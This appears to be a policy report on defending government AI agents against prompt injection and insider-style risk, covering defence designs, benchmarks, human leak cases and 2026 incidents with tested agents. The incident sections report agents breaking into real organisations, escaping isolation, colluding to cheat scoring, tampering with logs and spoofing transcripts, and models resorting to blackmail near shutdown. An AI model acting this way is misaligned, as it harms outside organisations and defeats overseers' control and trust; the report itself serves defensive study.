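Microsoft had a filter for hostile instructions, a mechanism that removed links, and a list of approved web addresses. The researchers at Aim Labs who found the flaw got past all three, and the data could leave through a Microsoft service on the approved list. Text in an email from a stranger could shape an outgoing request that contained internal data, and no software checked for that combination.

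Microsoft patched the flaw before the details became public, and there was no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack. Willison, who lists Copilot among many products with similar flaws, says vendors usually fix them by closing the route through which data could leave. This is quick and effective against the known attack, but if the assistant still reads strangers' text alongside private data, another way out would expose that data again.

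### Fixing the plan before reading

A more general remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. In the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a planning model has the tools and a quarantined model reads the untrusted text. The quarantined model has no tools, so a hostile letter can distort its answer but can't make it send or change anything.

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, also fixes the plan in advance. Suppose a caseworker asks the benefits agent to find the new address in a letter and send the claimant a standard confirmation:

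1. The planning model sees only the caseworker's request. It writes a short program that reads the letter, extracts the address, looks up the claimant and sends the confirmation.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the address, a separate model reads the letter and returns it. The planning model never sees the letter.
4. The software tags each value with its source and the people allowed to read it, and checks the tags before each tool call.

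An instruction hidden in the letter can't add a step, such as opening another claimant's file, because the program already exists. It could still supply a false address. The tag shows that the address came from the letter, so the agency could require a caseworker to confirm it before the software changes the record.

CaMeL's weakness is that someone has to know the steps beforehand, so it suits instructions such as "send a confirmation to the address in this letter" much better than "do whatever this letter requires".

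### Labelling data as it moves

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent plan as it goes but uses software outside the model to track what each decision depends on. Every piece of data carries one label marking it as trusted or untrusted and another listing who may read it.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read it. For example, if a caseworker and a supervisor may read a medical note, and the supervisor and an investigator may read a fraud note, only the supervisor may read a summary of both.

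Before each tool call, the software can apply two rules:

- An action with consequences may go ahead only if the agent chose it on the basis of trusted data.
- Information may go to a set of recipients only if every one of them is allowed to read it.

These rules alone would severely limit the agent, because opening one letter would make the whole session untrusted, much as in the flexible integrity policy that MITRE considered in the 1970s. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without processing the text.

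Sometimes the next step depends on the untrusted content. The planning model can then send a question to a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. For example, "Does this letter report a change of address?" allows only yes or no, which is one bit of information. A choice from a list of 20 request types carries about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20). Neither answer can contain an attacker's instruction, so the agency can let the planning model act on it. The letter can still cause the quarantined model to choose the wrong answer from those allowed.

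FIDES stops the agent from passing on restricted data directly, but it doesn't stop an outsider from inferring information from the agent's choice of actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL has a similar gap and that its designers demonstrated two such leaks.

The labels also have to be right. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. An agency should treat unlabelled data as untrusted. Even its own claimant files need care, because they contain scans of earlier letters. The agency can trust a payment date that its own software recorded, but the letters remain untrusted however long they have been on file.

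### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace messaging, where some of the data the agent reads contains hostile instructions. Costa and colleagues obtained the results below by running FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The completion rates are simple averages of their figures for the four settings.

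| Configuration | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 152 | 84% |
| Basic agent, label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 50% |

The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues inspected by hand and judged harmless or wrongly scored. Under AgentDojo's automatic scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with checks, instead of none.

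Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with the same checks. But its completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. In banking, completion fell from 99% to 53%, largely because many of the tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks deliberately block. This is discouraging for the benefits agency, whose work resembles the banking tasks more than the office ones.

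Some of the loss came from the model's difficulty in handling variables. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Better models may therefore recover some of the lost usefulness, but they still can't complete tasks that the rules forbid.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. They also report that CaMeL processed almost three times as much text. CaMeL's test used a different model from the main FIDES test, so the two completion rates don't show which design is better.

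### Harder tests in 2026

The AgentDojo benchmark makes designs that fix the plan early look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. It introduced a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this, for example because a purchase turns out to need a code sent by email. The data the agent reads in these tasks also contains helpful instructions, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring every instruction it finds there.

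These are some of their results. All the defences except Meta SecAlign, which is a model in its own right, ran on GPT-4o.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text for the model | 55% | 28% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filters suspicious text | 60% | 27% |
| ProtectAI | Filters suspicious text | 0% | 1% |
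| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 55% | 9% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's perfect security means little here because an agent that completes no tasks gives an attacker little to exploit. But a government office may lose less usefulness than this test suggests. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, whereas an agency could have a caseworker approve unexpected steps.

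A later design did much better on the same benchmark. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records where each value in a tool call came from and blocks calls that break a rule. It then sends the agent a message identifying the broken rule and where to get the value instead. With the open model Qwen3 235B, the agent completed 61% of the AgentDyn tasks and no attack succeeded.

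Usefulness depended mostly on the explanation. When the software ended the task at the first violation, task completion fell by 36.2 percentage points compared with no defence. It fell by 10.5 points with a vague warning and rose by 6.5 points with a specific explanation. On AgentDojo's office tasks, the full system raised average completion across five models by 12.7 points.

This is good evidence that outside checks don't have to make an agent much less useful, but the result depended partly on rules that another model wrote for each task, using examples the researchers had corrected by hand. In AgentDyn, the required information and the hostile instruction are sometimes in the same document, so the system also uses a model to check whether the text contains instructions, and this check can fail like any other filter. Between 0.2% and 14% of attacks still succeeded across the four benchmarks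 that Summers and colleagues used.

Flow control can also reduce the number of approvals. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that asked a person only when a call failed the label checks needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals than an agent that asked before every consequential call, and completed the same share of tasks. *SPIDES* (2026) labels the parts of a web page and reports high task completion and no successful attacks against five models. However, the researchers built the test site, MicroNet, themselves, and a site's operator has to supply the labels. An agency could label its own forms but not the rest of the web.

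### Filters and training

Filters and training reduce the chance that an attack works, but they don't remove the agent's ability to do what the attacker wants. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one attempt to succeed.

Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in simulated attacks on coding agents. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, a hundred attempts would have produced a success about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰), so the model resisted repeated attacks better than the single-attempt rate suggests. But an agency that accepts letters from anyone can't limit an attacker to one attempt.

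Published test results can also make filters look better than they are. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study of 12 defences, most of which had stopped nearly all attacks in earlier published tests. When the study's researchers tailored attacks to each defence, over 90% succeeded against most of them.

Outside enforcement has faced fewer tests of this kind. Narisetty and colleagues ran one on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks completed fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for a security vendor, used a small model and only one attack design, and have not had the results peer-reviewed. Their attack may also have been weak. Fixed rules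 are probably harder to defeat than filters, but that judgement rests mostly on how they work and only slightly on this experiment.

Filters and training are still useful when an attack involves no action for software to block. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied FIDES's rules to AgentDojo and brought successful attacks below 1%. The rest affected the agent's final written answer, which the software did not check. For example, a letter could make the benefits agent write a misleading summary without breaking any rule about tool calls, and the caseworker may refuse a payment because of that summary. Training the model to resist such instructions would help, as would having the caseworker read the letter.

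### CivicShield

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers of defence for public-facing government chatbots. The first strictly limits what each session may access. The next four screen inputs, classify what the user wants, track the conversation and look for unusual behaviour. The last two compare answers from several models and pass difficult cases to staff. The layers are meant mainly to defend against users who spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

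The evidence comes from a simulation with 1,436 scenarios that covered only the four middle layers. Together, these layers detected 72.9% of the attacks, including every attack that escalated gradually over a conversation. They also raised an alarm on 13.8% of harmless messages. Patil reduces this to an effective 2.9% by having the system flag doubtful messages instead of blocking them. Out of 10,000 harmless messages, about 290 would be wrongly blocked and 1,090 flagged for someone to review.

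Patil reports lower detection rates on independent tests than on scenarios he wrote himself (71.2% against 76.7% in one comparison, and 47% against 70% in another). This drop is a good reason to discount any result that designers obtain on their own examples.

The results include no agency's experience with CivicShield, and the simulation did not cover the access limits or the referral to staff. The access limits are the layer most like the designs described above, because they would still restrict a chatbot that an attack had manipulated. Patil also argues that several layers are much stronger than one, because an attack has to get through all of them. This depends on the layers failing independently, as with the copies of the benefits agent. Patil allows for some shared failures, but only tests against determined attackers could show how common they are.

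An agency could use CivicShield as a checklist, but it shouldn't give a chatbot access to claimants' records on the strength of these results.

### Redesigning the benefits agent

The original benefits agent breaks Meta's rule because it reads strangers' letters, opens claimant files and starts payments. Splitting it into a reader and a payer removed the direct route from letter to payment. But the reader still has access to the letter and the claimant's file at the same time, and it can trigger a payment through the queue.

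A stricter design would separate them further:

1. Ordinary software matches the letter to a claim, using the code printed on the agency's form.
2. A letter model with no tools and no access to files reads the letter. It returns one of 20 request types, any dates and amounts, and a yes or no to whether the letter asks for anything else.
3. A planning model receives these answers and the verified fields from the claimant's file, but not the letter or any earlier letters. It chooses one of the agency's approved procedures and may propose a payment.
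4. Software rejects any payment to a bank account that isn't already on file. It also marks which values came from the letter.
5. A caseworker compares the proposal with the letter and approves or rejects it.

A hostile letter can now produce a wrong request type or a false amount, which is roughly what a dishonest letter could do when people processed everything by hand. It can't make the agent open another file, change where money goes or write to an outsider.

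The agency gives up some functions in return:

| Function | After the redesign |
|---|---|
| Sort letters | Kept |
| Propose routine payments | Kept, with a caseworker's approval |
| Summarise the letter and the file together | Kept in a separate session that can only display text to the caseworker, with no links or images |
| Write individual replies to claimants | Drafts only; the agent can send nothing except standard letters |
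| Change bank details because a letter asks | Lost; the claimant has to confirm through another channel |
| Handle requests outside the 20 types | Lost; the letter goes to a caseworker |
| Make small payments without prior approval | Lost |

The last row removes the fourth stage of the agency's earlier plan. That stage saved little staff time, and its daily limit caps the loss but doesn't show that any given payment is right, so the limit is hard to count as the reliable check that Meta requires.

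Letters outside the 20 types are the larger burden. If they make up 30% of the 100,000 letters a year and each takes a caseworker 15 minutes, handling them takes 7,500 hours a year, or between four and five full-time staff. The agency can reduce this work by adding request types as patterns emerge. It should be more reluctant to let the planning model read the difficult letters directly, because an attacker could then reach the model just by writing an unusual letter.

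## What experience with human insiders shows

Governments have long faced a similar problem with their own staff. Some staff must handle secret material, and no check can guarantee that they will use it properly. The American record includes three large leaks by people with authorised access, and a terrorist attack that agencies might have prevented by sharing more of what they knew.

### Three leaks from the inside

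Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified documents in 2010, including military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan and State Department cables. Her job required reports about insurgents in her area, but her account also gave her access to a cable about a banking dispute in Iceland, and she could copy files onto rewritable discs at work. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Inside the Ring*, an Army investigation found lapses in security and personnel procedures that let her stay in the service and gain this access. Alexa O'Brien's *US v Pfc. Manning, Secretary of the Army 15-6* adds that the captain responsible for information security testified about a letter in which a general faulted him for not ensuring that the secure workplace was properly certified.

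The fullest account of Edward Snowden's leak is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). Snowden was a contractor who maintained computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii. In 2012 he began copying files in bulk with download tools meant for administrators. He then went beyond what his job required by searching colleagues' personal drives and persuading several colleagues to give him their credentials. The committee says he took about 1.5 million documents. The NSA's systems raised no alert about the volume, because moving large numbers of files between servers was part of his job. A fellow administrator asked why his files took up so much space, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

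The committee identified three fairly simple measures that would have prevented the loss or greatly reduced it: detecting misuse of the download tools, disabling removable media for staff who didn't need it, and requiring two people for each transfer to such media. The committee did not interview Snowden or his colleagues, and The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that he and other critics reject the committee's conclusions. Much of that dispute concerns his motives. Investigators cited by The Durango Herald also thought that the NSA should have easily detected his methods, which supports the finding about weak controls.

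The NSA responded with 40 security measures, but they took years to put in place. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (August 2016) examined seven of them and found two effective, two partly in place and three ineffective. The NSA had not cut the number of users with special privileges or the number of people allowed to move data onto removable media, and it did not fully monitor what privileged users did. The auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

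Jack Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, began posting classified material to an online chat group in 2022. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that he needed access to a top-secret network to maintain it, but did not need the intelligence stored there. Some staff in his unit believed that a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything they could find. The unit had also encouraged IT staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings, which made it harder to question what any of them needed to know.

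Colleagues noticed Teixeira reading or citing intelligence on four occasions between the summer of 2022 and January 2023. On the second, he was writing on a sticky note. They told him to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he did. Three people deliberately withheld full details from security officials, and the Air Force Inspector General says members of the unit feared the officials might "overreact". Proper reporting might have shortened the leak by several months. The night shift also worked largely unsupervised, with no controls on printing.

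All three leakers had a clearance and a valid login, so a barrier around the network could not have stopped them. The need-to-know rule applied to each, but it relied on users not to open material that their accounts could access. The benefits agency would repeat this mistake if it relied on instructions alone to keep its AI agent out of other claimants' files.

### What agencies failed to share

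Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies shared too little information. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one future hijacker, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put either man on a watchlist until August 2001, and the FBI began looking for them less than three weeks before the attacks. The 9/11 Commission wrote in 2004 that agencies upheld a "need-to-know" culture instead of a "need-to-share" one. The Commission did not claim that better sharing would certainly have stopped the plot.

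The benefits agency could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose the fraud team's file records that a claimant's partner threatened an official with a knife. If nobody outside the team can see this, another team might send a caseworker to the house alone. The agency could prevent this by sharing a one-line warning with other teams without giving them access to the rest of the file.

The Commission proposed a similar system. Agencies would first circulate each report in its most shareable form. Users could then request more detail, and the network would grant or refuse each request under set rules and record who had seen what. The Commission wanted these controls to apply to the data itself, not just to the network as a whole.

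### Whether wider sharing caused the leaks

The link between wider sharing and the later leaks is clearest in Manning's case. After 2001 the State Department put many cables in a database that military users could search over the Pentagon's secret network. Patrick Kennedy, then an under secretary of state, told a Senate committee in 2011 that this was part of the effort to share more after the September 11 attacks. Without the database, Manning, an analyst in Iraq, could hardly have copied 250,000 diplomatic cables, though she could still have taken the Army's own war reports.

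The link is weaker for Snowden and Teixeira. The House Intelligence Committee traced Snowden's documents to the NSA's internal network and to JWICS, a top-secret network that the intelligence agencies share. An administrator could have copied the NSA's internal files even if the agency had shared nothing with anyone else. Teixeira also used JWICS, but that network dates from the 1990s, and he had access because he maintained it.

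Insiders also did serious damage before 2001, under the older, more restrictive culture. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow on and off for about two decades. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba until her arrest in September 2001.

The evidence suggests that wider sharing increased how much material one person could take, at least in Manning's case, although digital records and cheap storage had the same effect in the same years. It does not show that sharing made people more likely to leak. Testing that would require comparing people with wide access to people with narrow access, including the great majority who never leaked anything.

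The leaks are also poor evidence against the Commission's proposal, because agencies widened access before they had built adequate controls. They were slow to add those controls even after Manning's leak. Homeland Security Today reports that a GAO audit found the Defense Department had a mixed record on the reforms President Obama ordered in response to the leak.

### The case for treating AI models as insiders

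The memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, published in June 2026, applies this experience to AI models in government. Pistillo and colleagues rely on four premises:

1. Models have authorised access to sensitive information and networks.
2. They can take actions that damage national security.
3. Harm does not have to be malicious to count as an insider risk.
4. Present insider programmes mostly do not cover them.

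Few people would dispute that an AI model can have an insider's access. US guidance also counts a "special understanding" of an organisation as a form of access, so a model that has learned where a network is weak would have access through that knowledge as well.

To show that models can do harm, Pistillo and colleagues match laboratory behaviour to official categories of insider harm. A model that secretly reports its operator to outsiders could be leaking, and one that copies itself elsewhere could be stealing government property. They accept that models may behave differently in deployment. Researchers design adversarial tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show what a model can do but not how often it would do so in normal use. The real-world incidents they cite, such as an agent deleting a company's database, look more like mistakes than betrayal.

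The premise that insider risk does not require malice makes the argument less dependent on those tests. Under US policy, an employee who accidentally sends a secret file to the wrong person is still an insider risk. An AI agent that makes the same mistake causes the same loss, whether or not it has anything like intentions. An agency that doubts every laboratory finding about disloyal models therefore still has a reason to manage AI agents as insiders.

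Pistillo and colleagues are right that most insider rules refer to a person or to personnel, but their premise about coverage is only partly convincing. They infer that models may pose a greater risk than staff, for whom detection programmes already exist. However, access controls, logging and security authorisations already apply to software, and insider rules still cover an employee who misuses an agent. The gap is narrower than the memorandum suggests. Agencies may still lack anyone responsible for noticing a pattern in an agent's behaviour over time and withdrawing its access, whereas for people the Air Force has a hub that combines warning signs from computer monitoring, human resources, law enforcement and other sources.

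Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish the memorandum's claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. The harm may be similar, but people and models differ in how they fail and in how an agency can stop them.

### Testing models instead of vetting them

Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, propose a kind of background check for models. Their main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues goals its operator did not intend while hiding this. No test can prove a model reliable, they say, so testers should look for evidence against it. They make four recommendations to US defence and intelligence agencies:

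- Test whether a model lies, sabotages its work, secretly takes extra permissions or evades oversight, and whether the controls around it hold when it does.
- Test it first in a controlled setting and then in realistic ones, starting with unclassified data and low stakes.
- Decide before testing which failure rates are acceptable.
- Write those rates into contracts for prototypes, and refuse to buy the full system if the model misses them.

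Setting the rates in advance makes it harder for officials to excuse a bad result from a system they already want. But Pistillo and Stix admit that nobody can yet set a precise threshold for scheming, so officials can only use the rates to rule out clearly unacceptable models. They also note that some models can tell when they are being tested, which makes a clean result less reassuring. Apollo Research runs such evaluations, so it has an interest in agencies requiring them. Still, the advice to limit what a model can do in case the tests miss something applies even if the tests are poor.

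### Where the comparison with people fails

Manning's decision to leak did not make other analysts leak, whereas copies of one model can fail together.

Two-person control, one of the measures that might have stopped Snowden, is much weaker when both parties are copies of the same AI model. Suppose one administrator in 1,000 would copy secret files for an outsider. If a second administrator, chosen independently, must approve each copy, both would be willing to do this in only about one pair in a million. If an AI agent has the same one-in-1,000 chance of misbehaving, and its approver is another copy that fails under the same conditions, the chance that both fail is still about one in 1,000. The agency therefore needs a person or a fixed software rule as the second approver.

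Deterrence doesn't work on AI agents as it does on human insiders either. People fear prison, although this may only change their methods. Teixeira reportedly worried about being caught copying out documents at work, so he took them home and photographed them. An AI agent has no salary or liberty to lose, and threatening it may be counterproductive. In simulations cited by Pistillo and Stix, some models resorted to blackmail when shutdown seemed imminent. Penalties can still influence the officials who decide what an agent may access.

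A background check assumes that a person's past is a guide to their future conduct, and this works imperfectly even for people. Snowden's reinvestigation in 2011 did not include his former CIA supervisors, and its only character references were his mother and his girlfriend. Investigators found negative information about Teixeira but did not pass it to his unit. An AI agent's past can be an even worse guide, because the supplier may replace the model while the agent keeps its name and permissions, leaving the agent with a record that belongs to a different model.

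AI agents can also act much faster than human insiders. Teixeira's colleagues had about six months to act between the first warning sign and the last. If the benefits agent had access to every file and opened 20 a second, it would open 18,000 in the 15 minutes before a reviewer looked at an alert. The agency therefore needs software that stops the agent automatically. The agent handles about 50 letters an hour, so a limit of 100 files an hour would rarely interfere with its normal work and would keep the loss in those 15 minutes to at most 100 files.

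### Where agents are easier to control

Nobody could be sure what Teixeira had written on his note, but an agency can record everything an AI agent reads and every tool call it makes. This works only if the agent cannot bypass the logging software. The NSA logged staff activity on ordinary workstations, but Snowden exploited a gap in how it had set up some of its machines.

Narrow permissions also make misuse easier to spot in the logs. Snowden's downloads blended in because his job involved moving files in bulk. If the benefits agent normally opens one file for each letter, a second file is unusual enough to investigate. An agent with a broad job would produce many more harmless exceptions, making a real warning easier to miss.

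An agency can also test an agent far more often than it can vet an employee. If a trial takes one minute, 100 copies can complete 30,000 trials in five hours, so the agency could test every new version overnight. Pistillo and Stix suggest that when a monitor flags something suspicious in real work, the agency save the agent's exact situation and run it thousands of times in a test environment to see what the agent might have done next, which no investigator can do with a person.

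Finally, an agency can suspend an AI agent without harming anyone's career. Some witnesses in Teixeira's unit said that formal discipline required slow coordination with another squadron, which encouraged supervisors to settle for informal notes. Suspicion alone can be enough to suspend an AI agent. Pistillo and colleagues recommend defining in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model, and responding to it with prompt containment and a formal review. The agency has to be able to revoke the agent's credentials from outside the agent and has to stop every copy that might share the fault.

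### Which safeguards carry over

Need to know carries over best, and software can enforce it more strictly for agents than most offices do for people. Other safeguards need more change:

| Safeguard for people | What to do for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Need to know | Keep it, and enforce it through permissions for each task |
| Monitoring of computer use | Keep it, and add limits that stop the agent automatically |
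| Two-person control | Use a person or a fixed software rule as the second approver |
| Background checks | Replace them with tests of every version in the agency's own setting |
| Threat of punishment | Replace it with technical limits, and hold a named official responsible for the agent's access |
| Reports from colleagues | Replace them with automatic alerts to the security office |
| Removing access when someone leaves | Keep it, and delete the agent's memory as well |

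Alerts should go straight to the security office because supervisors in Teixeira's unit received the warnings and passed on a much weaker version. According to CBS News, the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people for dereliction of duty after the investigation. A manager at the benefits agency would have a similar reason to play down an alert if suspending the agent caused letters to pile up.

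## What incidents and tests of AI agents show

When Pistillo and colleagues argued in June 2026 that AI models are insiders, their evidence came mostly from laboratories. Over the following months, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed that agents being tested had acted against real organisations, and Australia learned that an agent had opened private files on a government website. The useful questions about each case are which limit should have stopped the agent, whether that limit was in place, what the agent did, and what people changed afterwards.

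### Limits that were missing or misconfigured

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, one of them in four runs.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a piece of information on a machine and the model has to break in and find it. Anthropic told the models that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Anthropic had also switched off the filters and monitoring it uses on its public products.

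In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials, and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

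The models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that they were real, but carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned that it was not. The research model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but rightly warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

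Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its suppliers more strictly. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), it also paused some training and made organisational changes.

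Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The benefits agency could make a similar check before its agent handles any letters. A technician would use the agent's account to request a file that should be off limits and to try to open an outside web page. If either attempt succeeded, the agency would know that the limit was not being enforced.

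The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI deliberately left its internet connection open. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, to find out the most a capable attacker could do with these models. It ran the agents inside virtual machines to protect its other systems, but it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live.

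In 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

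AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. AISI is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

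The 8% is an average across models with very different rates. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected (21%), compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (about 3%) and none of the other five models' 44. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. One affected run could therefore help cause another, so the 122 runs provide less information than 122 independent runs would.

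Giving an AI agent too much access can also lead to harm when the agent itself does not malfunction. Salesloft's chat agent, Drift, talks to visitors on business websites. Customers connected it to their sales databases with access tokens, digital keys that let one program into another without a password. In August 2025, according to Google's threat intelligence team, attackers used stolen tokens to copy records from many companies' databases. The tokens worked for anyone who held them and gave access to far more than a chat agent needs to answer a visitor or book a meeting. Salesloft and Salesforce, the company that hosts the databases, then revoked all of Drift's tokens.

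Revoking the tokens ended the theft, but replacing them with equally broad ones would recreate the same weakness. If each token had opened only one record for 15 minutes, as the benefits agent's credentials do, the thieves would have gained very little.

### Barriers that agents got past

The intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, is more worrying because OpenAI had controls to isolate the models involved from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models got around these controls during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. The main one was an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

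OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

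noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, that 700 of them took part in the attack, and that their apparent aim was to learn how the scoring software worked. Of the transcripts the investigators examined, 7% were spoofed.

The agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared infrastructure, which gave them a way to communicate. An agency that counts each sandbox as a separate compartment could therefore overestimate its protection. Some of the agents' transcripts were false, and an investigator who had only those transcripts could have drawn the wrong conclusions. This is a strong reason to have software outside an agent's reach record what it does.

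The agents were also trying to do well on the test. Anthropic likewise found no sign that any model in its incidents was pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI says its agents acted to complete the task it had set. So an agency has reason to take this risk seriously even if it doesn't expect a model to turn against it. If the benefits agency judged its agent by the number of letters it closed, the agent might close letters without answering them.

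OpenAI had chances to act before the Hugging Face intrusion. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour that led to the intrusion emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI concluded that this was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

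OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They could therefore study how the agents carried out the attack, but the account of why nobody stopped the agents in May or June comes mainly from OpenAI.

In its technical report, OpenAI says it plans to strengthen network and access protections across its research systems, run regular automated security tests, improve its alerts and set up a central process for responding to incidents. It also plans to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they act. Only later tests can show whether these measures work.

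OpenAI also says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack, and Anthropic makes a similar claim about its own incidents. Both claims are plausible, and they suggest that an ordinary office version of a model is safer than the versions in these tests. But the companies are judging their safeguards against attacks they already know about. A government security team given a less restricted model would lack some of these safeguards and would need stronger barriers of its own.

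In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gathering information on public health spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent got into at least three government websites and opened private files containing general Medicare data. OpenAI's own review found no access to patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach as minor.

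The portal failed to keep those files private. OpenAI's agent was also running without the usual safeguards, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents made public on 23 November. The documents show that the agent had first tried and failed to get into another agency's system. An alert at that point might have protected the portal, but OpenAI didn't discover the breach until August.

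OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach in September by writing to a low-level public email inbox. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the government formally learned of it. The case shows that a duty to report needs a named recipient as well as a deadline.

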